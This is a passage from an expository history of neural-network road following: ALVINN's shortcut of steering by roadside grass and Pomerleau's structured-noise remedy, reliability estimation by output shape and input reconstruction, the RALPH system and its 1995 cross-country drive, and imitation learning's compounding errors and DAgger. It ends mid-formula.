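Shifted and rotated images showed the network the road from new positions, but they could not add roadside features missing from the original drive. ALVINN learned to drive a highway from about two miles of a person's driving, and on one such stretch, grass always lined the left side of the road. The network learned to steer by the grass, and the van swerved when it reached a bridge that had none. Pomerleau devoted a chapter of his thesis to this failure, with measurements, diagrams of the network's weights and a remedy.

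Fast training was one of ALVINN's main attractions, but it also helped limit the range of situations in the training data. Pomerleau (1992) pointed out in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that the faster a network learns, the fewer unusual situations its training includes. A typical four-minute session would include few passing cars, if any.

### The dark patch in the corner

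The training road was a four-lane highway with a grass median. Pomerleau had the van drive in the left lane, beside the median, to avoid the confusing effects of exit ramps. Grass looks dark in the blue part of the colour signal, so it formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the network's small image. The painted line at the left edge of the road appeared as a thin dark line beside the triangle, and the dashed lane markings appeared as faint light marks.

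The further left the van was, the larger the triangle of grass became and the more the van needed to steer right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the correct steering direction. The shifted images, in which the grass moved with the road, probably strengthened this link. A person driving on a highway stays near the middle of the lane, so most of the variation in the steering labels must have come from the shifts.

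The painted lines carried the same information as the roadside grass, but the network made little use of them. Pomerleau's diagrams showed that all four hidden units had large weights from the upper corners of the image and that the network largely ignored the centre and bottom. It relied on the right-hand corner because no passing car had appeared there during training.

Pomerleau tested the network on 180 recorded highway images, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left. The guardrail appeared as a bright triangle where the grass had been dark. The average steering error on those 32 images was more than double the average for the whole set. Because the whole set includes the guardrail images, their average error must have been at least two and a half times that of the other 148.

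This was an open-loop test, but Pomerleau concluded that the network would have steered off the road and crashed if it had been driving.

When Pomerleau let the network drive a stretch without guardrails, it covered about four miles. He called even this distance somewhat fortuitous, because there was very little traffic. When other vehicles did appear, the van often swerved towards or away from them, depending on whether they were brighter or darker than the background. These swerves were small enough for the safety driver to let the run continue. But at a bridge with concrete barriers along its edges, the van swerved so sharply that the driver had to take over.

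For highway driving, Pomerleau had already limited the network's sharpest turn to a radius of 100 metres, partly to reduce the risk of swerving suddenly into another lane. At 45 miles per hour, that turn still moves a vehicle about two metres sideways in one second.

### Why random noise made the steering worse

Researchers commonly added random noise to the inputs of a small training set to improve generalization, because the noise kept the network from depending on accidental details. Pomerleau cited an experiment by Sietsma and Dow in which a network classified waves by frequency. Adding noise during training cut its error rate on new, clean waves from 17% to 0.5%.

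Pomerleau tried this by training several networks on the same sequence of highway images as before, with independent Gaussian noise added to each pixel. He varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.4 to 1.2. All of these networks steered less accurately than the one trained without noise, and they did particularly badly on the guardrail images.

The noise had hidden the lane markings and left the grass visible. Independent errors tend to cancel when a hidden unit adds up many pixels. If the noise on each pixel has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise on the average of $n$ pixels is

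$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.8$, the average brightness of a 200-pixel patch is typically off by about 0.06, and that of a 20-pixel piece of painted line by about 0.18. The grass was the only distinct feature left in Pomerleau's noisy images, so the networks relied on it even more. On real roads, it was a less reliable cue than the painted lines because guardrails and barriers often hid it.

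Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found the same bias in image classifiers in 2019. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, they compared networks trained with and without Gaussian noise. Training with noise made networks more robust to fine-grained disturbances, but it also made them depend more on coarse patterns, which change slowly across the image. When the disturbance was coarse, the network trained with noise had more than twice the error rate of the one trained without it. Replacing a grass verge with a guardrail is also a coarse disturbance.

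### Structured noise

Pomerleau concluded that the noise had to resemble the changes that occur on a road. Objects such as guardrails and cars cover regions of the image with fairly uniform brightness. They appear, disappear or change colour as a unit, and they are more common towards the sides of the view than straight ahead. He wrote a program that added disturbances with these properties, which he called structured noise.

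Each time a training image came up, the program altered it with a probability of three in four. It left the image unchanged the rest of the time so that the network would still handle ordinary images well. The program changed at most one feature per image, because Pomerleau had found that a network trained this way could also handle several changed features at once.

The program picked a pixel at random, favouring those close to either upper corner, then collected all the connected pixels of similar brightness around it. If the region was about the size of a real object, from a few tens of pixels to several hundred, the program treated it as an existing feature and gave the whole region a new random brightness. This could turn the dark triangle of grass bright. If the new brightness matched the surroundings, the feature disappeared.

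If the region was too large or too small to be an object, the program treated it as background and drew a new feature there. The shape of this feature came from the network's own weights. The program chose a hidden unit $h$ at random and added pixel $i$ to the feature if

$$\alpha\,\lvert w_{ih}-w_{sh}\rvert + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert i-s\rVert < T ,$$

where $s$ is the starting pixel, $w_{ih}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to the hidden unit, $\lVert i-s\rVert$ is the distance between the two pixels, and $T$ limits the feature's size. With $\alpha=0$ the feature is a disc around the starting pixel. With $\alpha=1$ it includes every pixel whose weight is close enough to that of the starting pixel, wherever it is. Pomerleau drew $\alpha$ at random between 0.1 and 0.3, which produced compact patches that partly followed the network's detectors. The program then filled the patch with a random uniform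 brightness that contrasted with its surroundings.

The noise patches followed the network's weights for two reasons. First, roadside objects in a camera image tend to point towards the place where the road vanishes in the distance, and the network's detectors had already learned that orientation, so the program did not have to calculate it from the camera's position. Second, the noise most disturbed the features the network was using, because a patch that follows a detector covers weights of one sign, and their effects add up instead of cancelling as they would if the patch crossed both positive and negative weights.

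The steering label stayed the same throughout. A network that judged its position by the dark triangle would now give a wrong answer whenever the program brightened it, and training would reduce the weights responsible. Pomerleau changed the noise on every pass through the data to keep the network from learning it, the way an earlier network had learned the smear in shifted images.

Networks trained with structured noise steered more accurately on the full set of 180 test images than networks trained with Gaussian noise or none. On the 32 guardrail images, their error did not differ significantly from their average over the whole set. The weights from the upper corners had become small. Most of the detectors now located the line along the left edge of the lane, which was the most consistent feature of the road. The network relied little on the dashed line on the right, which was often hidden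 or absent.

Pomerleau then tested the new network on the highway where the first one had failed. It crossed the bridge, and its best run covered 21.2 miles at an average of 45 miles per hour, while 14 cars overtook the van. The run set a distance record for autonomous driving, nearly doubling the previous record, which Dickmanns's group had set on a closed stretch of Autobahn. It ended when the width of the road changed significantly and disrupted the network's steering.

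Comparing 21.2 miles with 4 exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because 21.2 miles was the best of several runs and traffic varied between runs. The other two runs that Pomerleau reported were each slightly over 10 miles. But the shortcut explanation is still better supported than most early accounts of this kind, because the second network crossed the bridge where the first one failed, and the weight diagrams and guardrail images both support the same explanation.

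The remedy covered only the changes Pomerleau had programmed. It altered patches of brightness but never the width of the road, and a change in width ended the record run. He also acknowledged that distracting features can appear in the center of the image, as when a car directly ahead hides the middle of the road. Snow makes the road darker than its surroundings instead of lighter, so he suggested inverting some of the training images.

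Artificial disturbances also have to resemble real ones fairly closely. Yin and colleagues tried to prepare an image classifier for fog by training it with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every scale, from coarse to fine. The noise did not look like fog, and training with it lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%.

### Why a longer drive might not have helped

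Pomerleau had a practical objection to the seemingly simpler solution of driving further during training until the route included some bridges. He wanted to build an advanced cruise control, and he thought nobody would use one that took too long to train. He also doubted that even unlimited driving would be enough. The grass is a good guide to steering over many miles of highway, so a network that uses it everywhere and steers badly on a few bridges can have a lower total error than one that ignores it.

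An invented example makes the argument concrete (the numbers are not Pomerleau's). Suppose a network estimates the van's sideways position from two cues, the lane lines and the grass. The estimate from the lines has an error variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared error), and the estimate from the grass has an error variance of 0.25. The errors are independent and average zero. The network gives the grass a weight $w$ and the lines a weight $1-w$. On a bridge, the error variance of the grass estimate rises to 4. If a fraction $p$ of the training examples come from bridges, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

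$$E(w) = (1-w)^2 + (0.25 + 3.75\,p)\,w^2 ,$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{1}{1.25 + 3.75\,p} .$$

| Training examples with disturbed grass | Best weight on grass | Squared error on ordinary road | Squared error on bridges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 2.46 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Making bridges 1% of the training road barely changes the weight. A network that ignored the grass would have an error of 1 everywhere, which on bridges is much better than the 2.46 of the network that uses the grass. But the network that uses the grass has an average error of only 0.22, so training favours it. Driving ten times as far makes no difference if bridges still account for 1% of the road.

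In the last row, structured noise disturbs the grass in three out of four images. Pomerleau's program disturbed it less often, since some of its alterations fell elsewhere in the image. If half of the alterations affected the grass, the best weight would be 0.38. The table also shows that the error on ordinary road rises as the network relies less on the grass. Pomerleau did not separately report the error on the 148 images without guardrails, so it is unclear whether this happened to his network.

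The example assumes that the network must use the same weights everywhere. A network with enough hidden units could learn to steer by the grass where there is some and by the lines on bridges, and more data would then help. But if bridges make up 1% of the data, switching perfectly between the two would only reduce the average error from about 0.223 to 0.206. A network with four hidden units, trained for a few minutes, was unlikely to learn to do this.

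The example also assumes that training finds the best weight. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that networks can rely on an easily extracted cue more than its accuracy justifies. They made images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape partly predicted the correct category. When the circle was much larger, an image network relied more on its colour, even though the square's colour was the better predictor. In related tests without images, purely linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single layer of S-shaped hidden units produced it. ALVINN had such a layer, so it may have relied on the large patch of grass even more than the calculation suggests.

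Robots trained on far larger datasets still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part. They seem to have relied more on the scene than on the instruction.

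Xing and colleagues explained this with a simple model of two equally large sets of recordings that have no tasks or backgrounds in common. They measured how strongly the background predicts the task on a scale from 0 to 1 and obtained

$$\frac{4}{C+4} ,$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and backgrounds within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one task and one background, $C$ is zero and the background predicts the task perfectly. With two equally likely tasks and two equally likely backgrounds in each set, $C$ is 4 and the value falls to 0.5. The number of recordings does not enter the formula. More of the same recordings would therefore leave the shortcut just as useful, which agrees with Pomerleau's argument. Like him, Xing and colleagues reduced the problem by altering existing images to add the missing variety.

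### Training on disagreements

Developers can also give rare cases more influence by training the network only on images where its steering disagrees with the person's, or by penalizing large errors more heavily. In the invented example, counting each bridge image 25 times would raise the bridges' share from 1% to about 20% and lower the weight on grass to 0.50.

Pomerleau had three objections to the method. First, the network would learn to copy the driver's lapses of attention, a problem he had also met when choosing examples for the training buffer. Second, the method could only emphasize situations that occurred during training, so a network trained on a road without a bridge would still learn to rely on the grass. Structured noise could prepare a network for a bridge it had never seen. Third, the driver would have to drive for much longer to encounter every kind of misleading feature.

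The first objection still applies to current methods. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines techniques that give more weight to examples with high errors, on the assumption that a shortcut fails on them. Mislabelled examples also have high errors, so these techniques emphasize them too. The paper instead proposes giving more weight to examples that resemble a small, carefully labelled reference set. This avoids copying labelling mistakes, but someone has to assemble the set and mark which examples contradict the shortcut. For ALVINN, that would have meant collecting images of bridges and guardrails, and so knowing in advance that they mattered.

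Pomerleau also considered removing the connections from the edges of the image so that the network could not use the roadside. He rejected this because the position of irrelevant features depends on the camera and the road and is hard to specify before training. With structured noise, the network could still use a feature near the edge if it proved reliable.

### The tank story and the name "shortcut learning"

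A much better-known story about a neural network and a misleading cue probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the researchers' photographs but fails on new ones because it has learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. All the researchers' photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and those without on sunny days.

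*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the tank story and finds no original source. The versions differ on nearly everything, including the decade, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the network detected clouds, shadows or badly developed film. The earliest printed version in the collection is from 1992, the same year as Pomerleau's thesis, and is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who call the story a "legend". Jeff Kaufman searched for the source separately in *Detecting Tanks* and thought someone had probably made the story up to illustrate a common mistake.

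The story of the tank-detecting network may have begun with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in the online post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled a talk on such a network in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. He stood up afterwards and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The post identifies the likely subject of the talk as work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, published in 1964. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier project report describes processing that removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made Fredkin's explanation unlikely.

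*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recommends using real cases instead of the tank story, and ALVINN is a good one. Pomerleau identified the road features involved, measured the errors they caused, located the responsible weights and showed that a change in training removed most of the problem. His training data accurately recorded an ordinary piece of highway, so the case also shows that such failures don't come only from careless photography, as the tank story can suggest.

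The general name for these failures, shortcut learning, came much later. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected examples, including the tank legend, that researchers had described under many terms. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, which also involves grass, an image classifier recognizes cows in pastures but not on a beach because it has learned to use the pasture as evidence of a cow.

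Shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A network that steered by the grass would have passed a test on other images from the same two miles of highway.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut with drawings of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weight to each hidden unit, learned to classify the shapes by position. When they moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have used this shortcut. ALVINN was fully connected, so it could easily give special importance to one corner.

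Geirhos and colleagues noted that it was impossible to tell from those drawings that shape was the intended cue, because position fitted every example equally well. The same is true of the grass and the lane lines on Pomerleau's training road, and of training levels where two possible goals fit equally well. More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Geirhos and colleagues observed that larger datasets rarely remove opportunities for shortcuts, but that altering the training data to block a particular shortcut can work, as it did for Pomerleau.

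## Recognising unfamiliar roads, 1992 to 1995

Structured noise prepared ALVINN for changes at the roadside, but snow changed the whole image. A network that Pomerleau trained in sun, cloud or rain could drive in all three. However, a network trained without snow could not drive in snow, and vice versa. In ALVINN's images, bare ground was darker than the road but snow-covered ground was brighter, so snow reversed the contrast between road and ground.

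A single network could handle different conditions if its training was varied enough. Pomerleau trained one on a stored mixture of snowy and snowless images, and it drove in both. He had also used artificial training images in which some roads were lighter than their surroundings and others darker. But learning both cases took much longer, and real roads rarely switch from one to the other, so he stopped training networks to handle both. He preferred a separate small network for each kind of road, which kept training short.

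The van then needed a way to detect when its current network no longer suited the road, because a network produces a steering direction for any image. When a one-lane path opened into a two-lane street, the network trained on the path steered wrongly, but its steering command looked no different from a correct one.

ALVINN worked better in fog. *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1995), a Carnegie Mellon report to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes a controlled test in which researchers trained networks on clear images of three types of road, then tested them on other images from the same roads with simulated fog. Accuracy held up until visibility fell to about 300 metres, then dropped quickly.

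The report defines visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. In uniform fog, a line 50 metres ahead therefore keeps about half its contrast when visibility is 300 metres, and about a seventh when visibility is 100 metres. Fog weakens the features a network uses but leaves them in the same places, and it doesn't turn a light road dark.

### Judging a network by the shape of its output

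Pomerleau's simplest detector, Output Appearance Reliability Estimation, used the hill of outputs that ALVINN's networks learned to produce. On a confusing image, the hill came out misshapen. The computer found the ideal hill that best fitted the actual outputs and measured the remaining mismatch:

$$E = \sum_j \bigl(n_j - n_j^{*}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $n_j$ is the weighted sum that enters output unit $j$, before the S-shaped function, and $n_j^{*}$ is the value that would produce the ideal hill.

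Using the weighted sums from before the S-shaped function was applied made the measure more sensitive. When a network handles an image badly, the top of its output hill drops first, where the outputs are close to their maximum and the function is almost flat. ALVINN used the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1. With that function, a drop in output from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a drop of 0.81 in the weighted sum, whereas a drop from 0.54 to 0.50 corresponds to one of only 0.05. A comparison of outputs would treat the two drops alike. Pomerleau found that using the weighted sums raised the correlation with steering error by 0.1 to 0.2.

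To measure that correlation, he recorded a person's steering and the network's while the person drove. It averaged 0.82 over several types of road. A correlation of 1 would mean that the mismatch and the steering error rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

The result depended on the hill. The correlation was only about 0.3 for networks with one unit per steering direction and no hill. A single graded output would have been useless for this purpose, because every value is a valid steering direction.

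Other researchers had tried similar measures on handwritten digits and speech with little success. Linden and Kindermann found that a digit network often classified random patterns as a particular digit with high confidence. Pomerleau reasoned that a few pixels can decide between a 5 and a 6, so those pixels need large weights, and a meaningless image that happens to contain them produces a clear answer. A road image, by contrast, contains many features that each contribute a little. A well-formed hill appears only when most of them support the same direction, and then the direction is probably right.

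This explanation depends on no single feature dominating the network's output. A network that relied on one large patch of roadside grass might produce a neat hill of activation centred on the wrong steering direction.

Forks had made the 1988 network waver between branches. Now, when the output split into two peaks and the mismatch jumped, the computer could tell that the van had reached an intersection. A simple map then supplied an instruction such as "turn right", and the computer followed the right-hand peak. The van completed a 400-metre course with three intersections this way, without needing a precise map.

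Pomerleau also found a case in which a network's output did not reveal that a road was unfamiliar. He trained the network on drawn two-lane roads with unbroken lines, then showed it one with a long gap in the right-hand line. The output was almost the same as for an ordinary road, and its shape was slightly closer to the ideal. Straight ahead was a sensible direction, so the network had not made a steering error. But the gap could have marked an exit that the van was supposed to take, and the output did not indicate that possibility.

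### Rebuilding the image

To detect the gap, Pomerleau checked how well the input image could be reconstructed from the network's hidden units alone. ALVINN's four or five hidden units could not represent every possible image. They represented the positions of features common in training, such as road edges and lane lines, so the reconstruction should be fairly accurate for a familiar road and poor for an unfamiliar one. He called this method Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation.

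He first tried working back from the ideal output to an image that would produce it. This gave blurred composites, because many different views require the same steering. When a network was trained on two roads at different angles, both of which required driving straight ahead, the result was an image of the two roads on top of each other.

Running the first layer of weights backwards from the hidden units worked better. The reconstructed brightness of pixel $i$ was

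$$r_i = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_h w_{ih}\,o_h\Bigr),$$

where $o_h$ is the activity of hidden unit $h$ and $w_{ih}$ is its weight from pixel $i$. An active unit thus brightened the pixels that normally excited it and darkened those that inhibited it. But the hidden units still had no reason to distinguish two views that required the same steering.

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes a version in which Pomerleau added 960 outputs and trained the network to reproduce its input image on them while it learned to steer. This forced the hidden units to represent different views differently. With four hidden units, the extra outputs nearly doubled the number of weights, but Pomerleau noticed no loss of steering performance.

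The computer scored each reconstruction $R$ of an image $I$ by

$$1-\rho(I,R), \qquad \rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where the bars are averages over the pixels and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. The score ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

| Method | Network | Correlation with steering error |
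| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the output | Steering only | 0.87 |
| Weights run backwards | Steering only | 0.76 |
| Shape of the output | Steering and reconstruction | 0.90 |
| Trained reconstruction | Steering and reconstruction | 0.92 |

All four figures come from the same test road, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.90 is too small to show that reconstruction predicts errors better. The road also made the task fairly easy. It began as a one-lane path like those in training, passed through intersections and ended as a two-lane street. A detector could score well by telling these sections apart, even if it could not detect small steering errors on the one-lane path. The test was also open-loop, so it probably included few off-centre views.

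### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The network steered correctly at the gap in the lane line, even though the gap was unfamiliar. It also steered correctly on the test road at a left bend sharper than most in training, but the score from the backwards weights rose because the view was unusual. If the van had slowed down there, it would have been unnecessary.

| Situation | Shape of the output | Reconstruction | Steering |
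| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path like those in training | Clear hill | Close match | Correct |
| Fork | Two hills | Two roads superimposed | Wrong |
| Two-lane street, network trained on one lane | Hill without its sharp peak | Poor match | Wrong |
| Drawn road with a gap in its line | Clear hill | Gap filled in | Correct |

The shape of the output can overestimate a network's reliability in a new situation, while how well the network reconstructs its input can underestimate it when the new feature is irrelevant to steering. Pomerleau suggested that combining the two measures might give the most accurate estimate.

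The two measures could give very different results in snow. If snow turned an image into its exact negative, and the network's units had no constant terms, every hidden unit, steering output and reconstructed pixel would change sign, because the hyperbolic tangent is symmetrical about zero. The hill in the steering output would turn upside down, which is easy to detect. The reconstruction would also become negative, so the reconstruction error would not change. Real snow does not produce an exact negative, but a detector that measures only reconstruction error could still miss much of a change that leaves the van unable to drive.

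Both measures can only detect signs that usually accompany an error, because the correct answer is unknown while the network is driving. If an image looks ordinary and all the usual features support the wrong direction, both measures will indicate that the network is reliable.

### Choosing among specialists

Both detectors let Pomerleau run several networks at once and use whichever seemed most reliable. The computer used the shape of the output to choose among a one-lane network, a two-lane network and a network that steered from laser reflections. When the camera signal failed on a one-lane road, the van switched smoothly to the laser network. With reconstruction as the criterion, the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. It also drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor.

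Earlier systems had used an additional network to decide how much weight to give each specialist. Those weights can show that the two-lane specialist suits a road better than the one-lane specialist, but not that both are unsuitable. Pomerleau's detectors rated each specialist separately, so poor scores for all of them indicated that the road required a new specialist. He could also add one without retraining the others.

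Someone still had to train the new specialist network, which by 1995 took about two minutes. A vehicle travelling at 55 miles per hour covers nearly two miles in that time. According to NHTSA's report, this delay was a problem for a system meant to warn drivers who were leaving the road, because it could give no warnings during training. It would also be learning from a driver who might be drowsy or distracted. Using a library of ready-made networks had brought only limited success.

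### RALPH replaces ALVINN

For a while, Carnegie Mellon researchers tried to extend ALVINN. VisionBib's bibliography *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* lists a successor network called MANIAC and a system that turned the camera to see around sharp bends, both from 1993. But Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student in the group, recalled in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that by late 1994 Pomerleau thought training speed and performance would keep ALVINN from handling all roads in all weather. Jochem wrote that Pomerleau had a new idea while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains and dropped ALVINN at once. By April or May 1995, Pomerleau had built RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler.

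RALPH, which was not a neural network, was designed on the assumption that useful features of any kind ran parallel to the road. It resampled the part of the camera image showing the ground about 20 to 70 metres ahead into a 30-by-32-pixel view from above, in which lane lines no longer converged.

To find the road's curvature, it tried several possible curves and shifted each row of pixels sideways by the amount needed to straighten that curve. For a bend of radius $r$, a row at distance $y$ needs a shift of

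$$r-\sqrt{r^2-y^2}\;\approx\;\frac{y^2}{2r}.$$

To test a guess at the road's curve, RALPH shifted each row of the camera image sideways to straighten the road. For a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the shift was 0.4 metres for the nearest row and 4.9 metres for the furthest. RALPH then added up the brightness in each column. If the guess was right, a lane line or rut fell into one or two columns and the totals changed abruptly there, whereas a wrong guess spread the feature over many columns and the totals changed gradually. RALPH chose the curve that gave the sharpest changes.

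RALPH also used the 32 column totals to find the van's position in the lane. It stored a template of totals recorded when the van was in the middle, and slid the current totals left and right until they best matched it. The size of that shift gave the van's distance from the centre. Unlike ALVINN, RALPH did its shifting while it drove and calculated the correction from geometry, so it needed no recovery examples.

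Adapting to a new road meant replacing 32 numbers instead of retraining about four thousand weights. A driver could centre the van and press a button, and RALPH would have a new template in under a tenth of a second. It could also make one without help, as Pomerleau explained in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, the patent he applied for in July 1995. While RALPH steered by the nearby road, it used the curvature it had just found to straighten the most distant rows and built a second template from them. Each new image contributed about 25% to this template, so after ten images less than 6% of the old content remained. (The main template took only 1% from each image, enough to follow slow changes such as the movement of the sun.)

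If the current road stopped matching the main template, RALPH first searched its library and then tried the template it had prepared from the road ahead. According to NHTSA's report, this adaptation took about two seconds. At 55 miles per hour, a vehicle takes three to four seconds to travel 70 to 100 metres, so the template could be ready before the vehicle reached the new surface.

RALPH still checked whether the road was familiar, but it could learn an unfamiliar one almost immediately. The method also suited snow, because the step between columns is just as sharp whether the road is lighter or darker than its surroundings. Pomerleau also proposed using the sharpness score to measure confidence. If no curve produced sharp steps, the image probably contained too few road-like features for the system to be trusted.

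In laboratory tests on recorded drives, RALPH's estimate of the lane centre differed from a researcher's by 13.2 cm on average, ranging from 11.1 cm on a highway at night to 15.8 cm on a rural road in glare. Some of this difference was human error, since two attempts by the researcher on the same tape differed by 7.3 cm.

### Who steered across America

In July 1995, Pomerleau and Jochem rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan, with a system called RALPH doing most of the steering. They called the trip "No Hands Across America". *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) lists the drive among RALPH's tests. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* also names RALPH, and adds that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. Some popular accounts, such as *The Neural Network That Drove Across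 America*, mistakenly credit ALVINN.

RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and sometimes because of shadows or a low sun. An unmarked new surface has few of the parallel features RALPH needed, whichever template it used. California's highways, which have raised dots instead of painted lines, were less of a problem. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau reported in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (1997) that RALPH used the dots together with pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder. By then RALPH was the vision system on two cars, a minivan and two city buses.

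The 1995 drive is strong evidence that RALPH could follow many kinds of highway. It provides little evidence about neural networks, and it should not count as a success for ALVINN's methods of training or detection. RALPH handled new roads well because Pomerleau had found an assumption that held on nearly all of them, but that assumption is no help in interpreting other things on the road.

Jochem gave Lindahl an example of this harder kind of unfamiliarity in *where autonomous vehicles will go next* (2026). In winter, people in Pittsburgh put chairs in parking spaces to reserve them. Local drivers understand this instantly, but an automated vehicle has to learn it. Jochem considers such rare cases among the hardest to learn. A reconstruction like Pomerleau's might show that the chair was unusual, but it could not show that the space was reserved.

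## Compounding errors and the DAgger algorithm, from 2010

Pomerleau made up for missing recovery examples by shifting road images and calculating the arc that led back, but most tasks have no such formula. His experiments also did not establish how fast errors grow without recovery examples. At Carnegie Mellon, Ross and Bagnell (2010) later proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* an upper bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it imitates. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps for which the policy acts.

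The cloned policy drove badly because its own actions shifted the distribution of inputs it saw. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain how Ross and Bagnell ruled out two more ordinary explanations. The policy was not too simple for the task, because even a linear one could work well, and it had not overfitted, because its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error.

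### Where the square comes from

Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step spent off the road. In states the expert visits, the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step. This rate applies until the clone's first mistake, which may take the vehicle somewhere the expert never went. The expert's recordings contain no information about how the clone behaves there, and in the worst case every remaining step receives a penalty of 1.

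A first mistake at step $t$ then costs at most $T-t+1$, counting the step on which it happens. Adding up over all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The clone can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, so $T$ is squared in the error bound. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, a set of lecture notes (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), doesn't count the step on which the mistake happens and arrives at $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$.

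Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode when policy $\pi$ acts, and $\pi_E$ for the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+\epsilon T^2 .$$

This is about twice the sum above because $\epsilon$ is an average over the episode, and the mistakes may all come at the start. A clone that errs on the first step with probability $\epsilon T$, and never errs otherwise, has an average error of $\epsilon$. A mistake on the first step spoils the whole episode, so the extra cost is $\epsilon T \times T = \epsilon T^2$, and no smaller bound can hold for every task.

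With an error rate of one in a thousand and an expert who never incurs any cost, the expected costs are:

| Steps | Each mistake costs 1, then the clone recovers | Every step from the first mistake on costs 1 | Bound, $\epsilon T^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Increasing the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the total error for the clone that never recovers, but only doubles it for the one that does. Both clones would score the same on an open-loop test using the expert's recordings.

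Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles ALVINN's feedback unit of 1988. A learner predicts each item in a sequence using the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last answer. If there are two possible answers, one mistake can make every later answer wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong answers in 100, compared with 0.1 if the learner always received the correct previous item.

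### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act during training while the expert supplied the correct actions for the states the learner reached. In their simplest algorithm, forward training, each time step has its own policy. The policy for step 1 learns from the expert's actions in the starting states. Running that policy leads to the states for step 2, where the expert supplies the correct actions for the second policy to learn from, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet, but an episode of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained in order.

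Their other algorithm, SMILe, built up a random mixture of policies over many rounds. It did not need a separate policy for each step, but the finished controller still sometimes used the worse policies in the mixture.

Ross and colleagues then introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
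2. That policy performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each state the policy reached.
4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with each new policy and finally keeps the one that does best in validation.

In the simple version, the expert's answers don't affect the vehicle while the learner drives. If the learner is heading for the right-hand verge, it keeps going, and the dataset gains an image of the approaching verge labelled "steer left". Keeping the old data prevents forgetting, as Pomerleau's buffer did.

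The expert can also share control. In round $i$, the acting policy is

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\,\pi_E+(1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i ,$$

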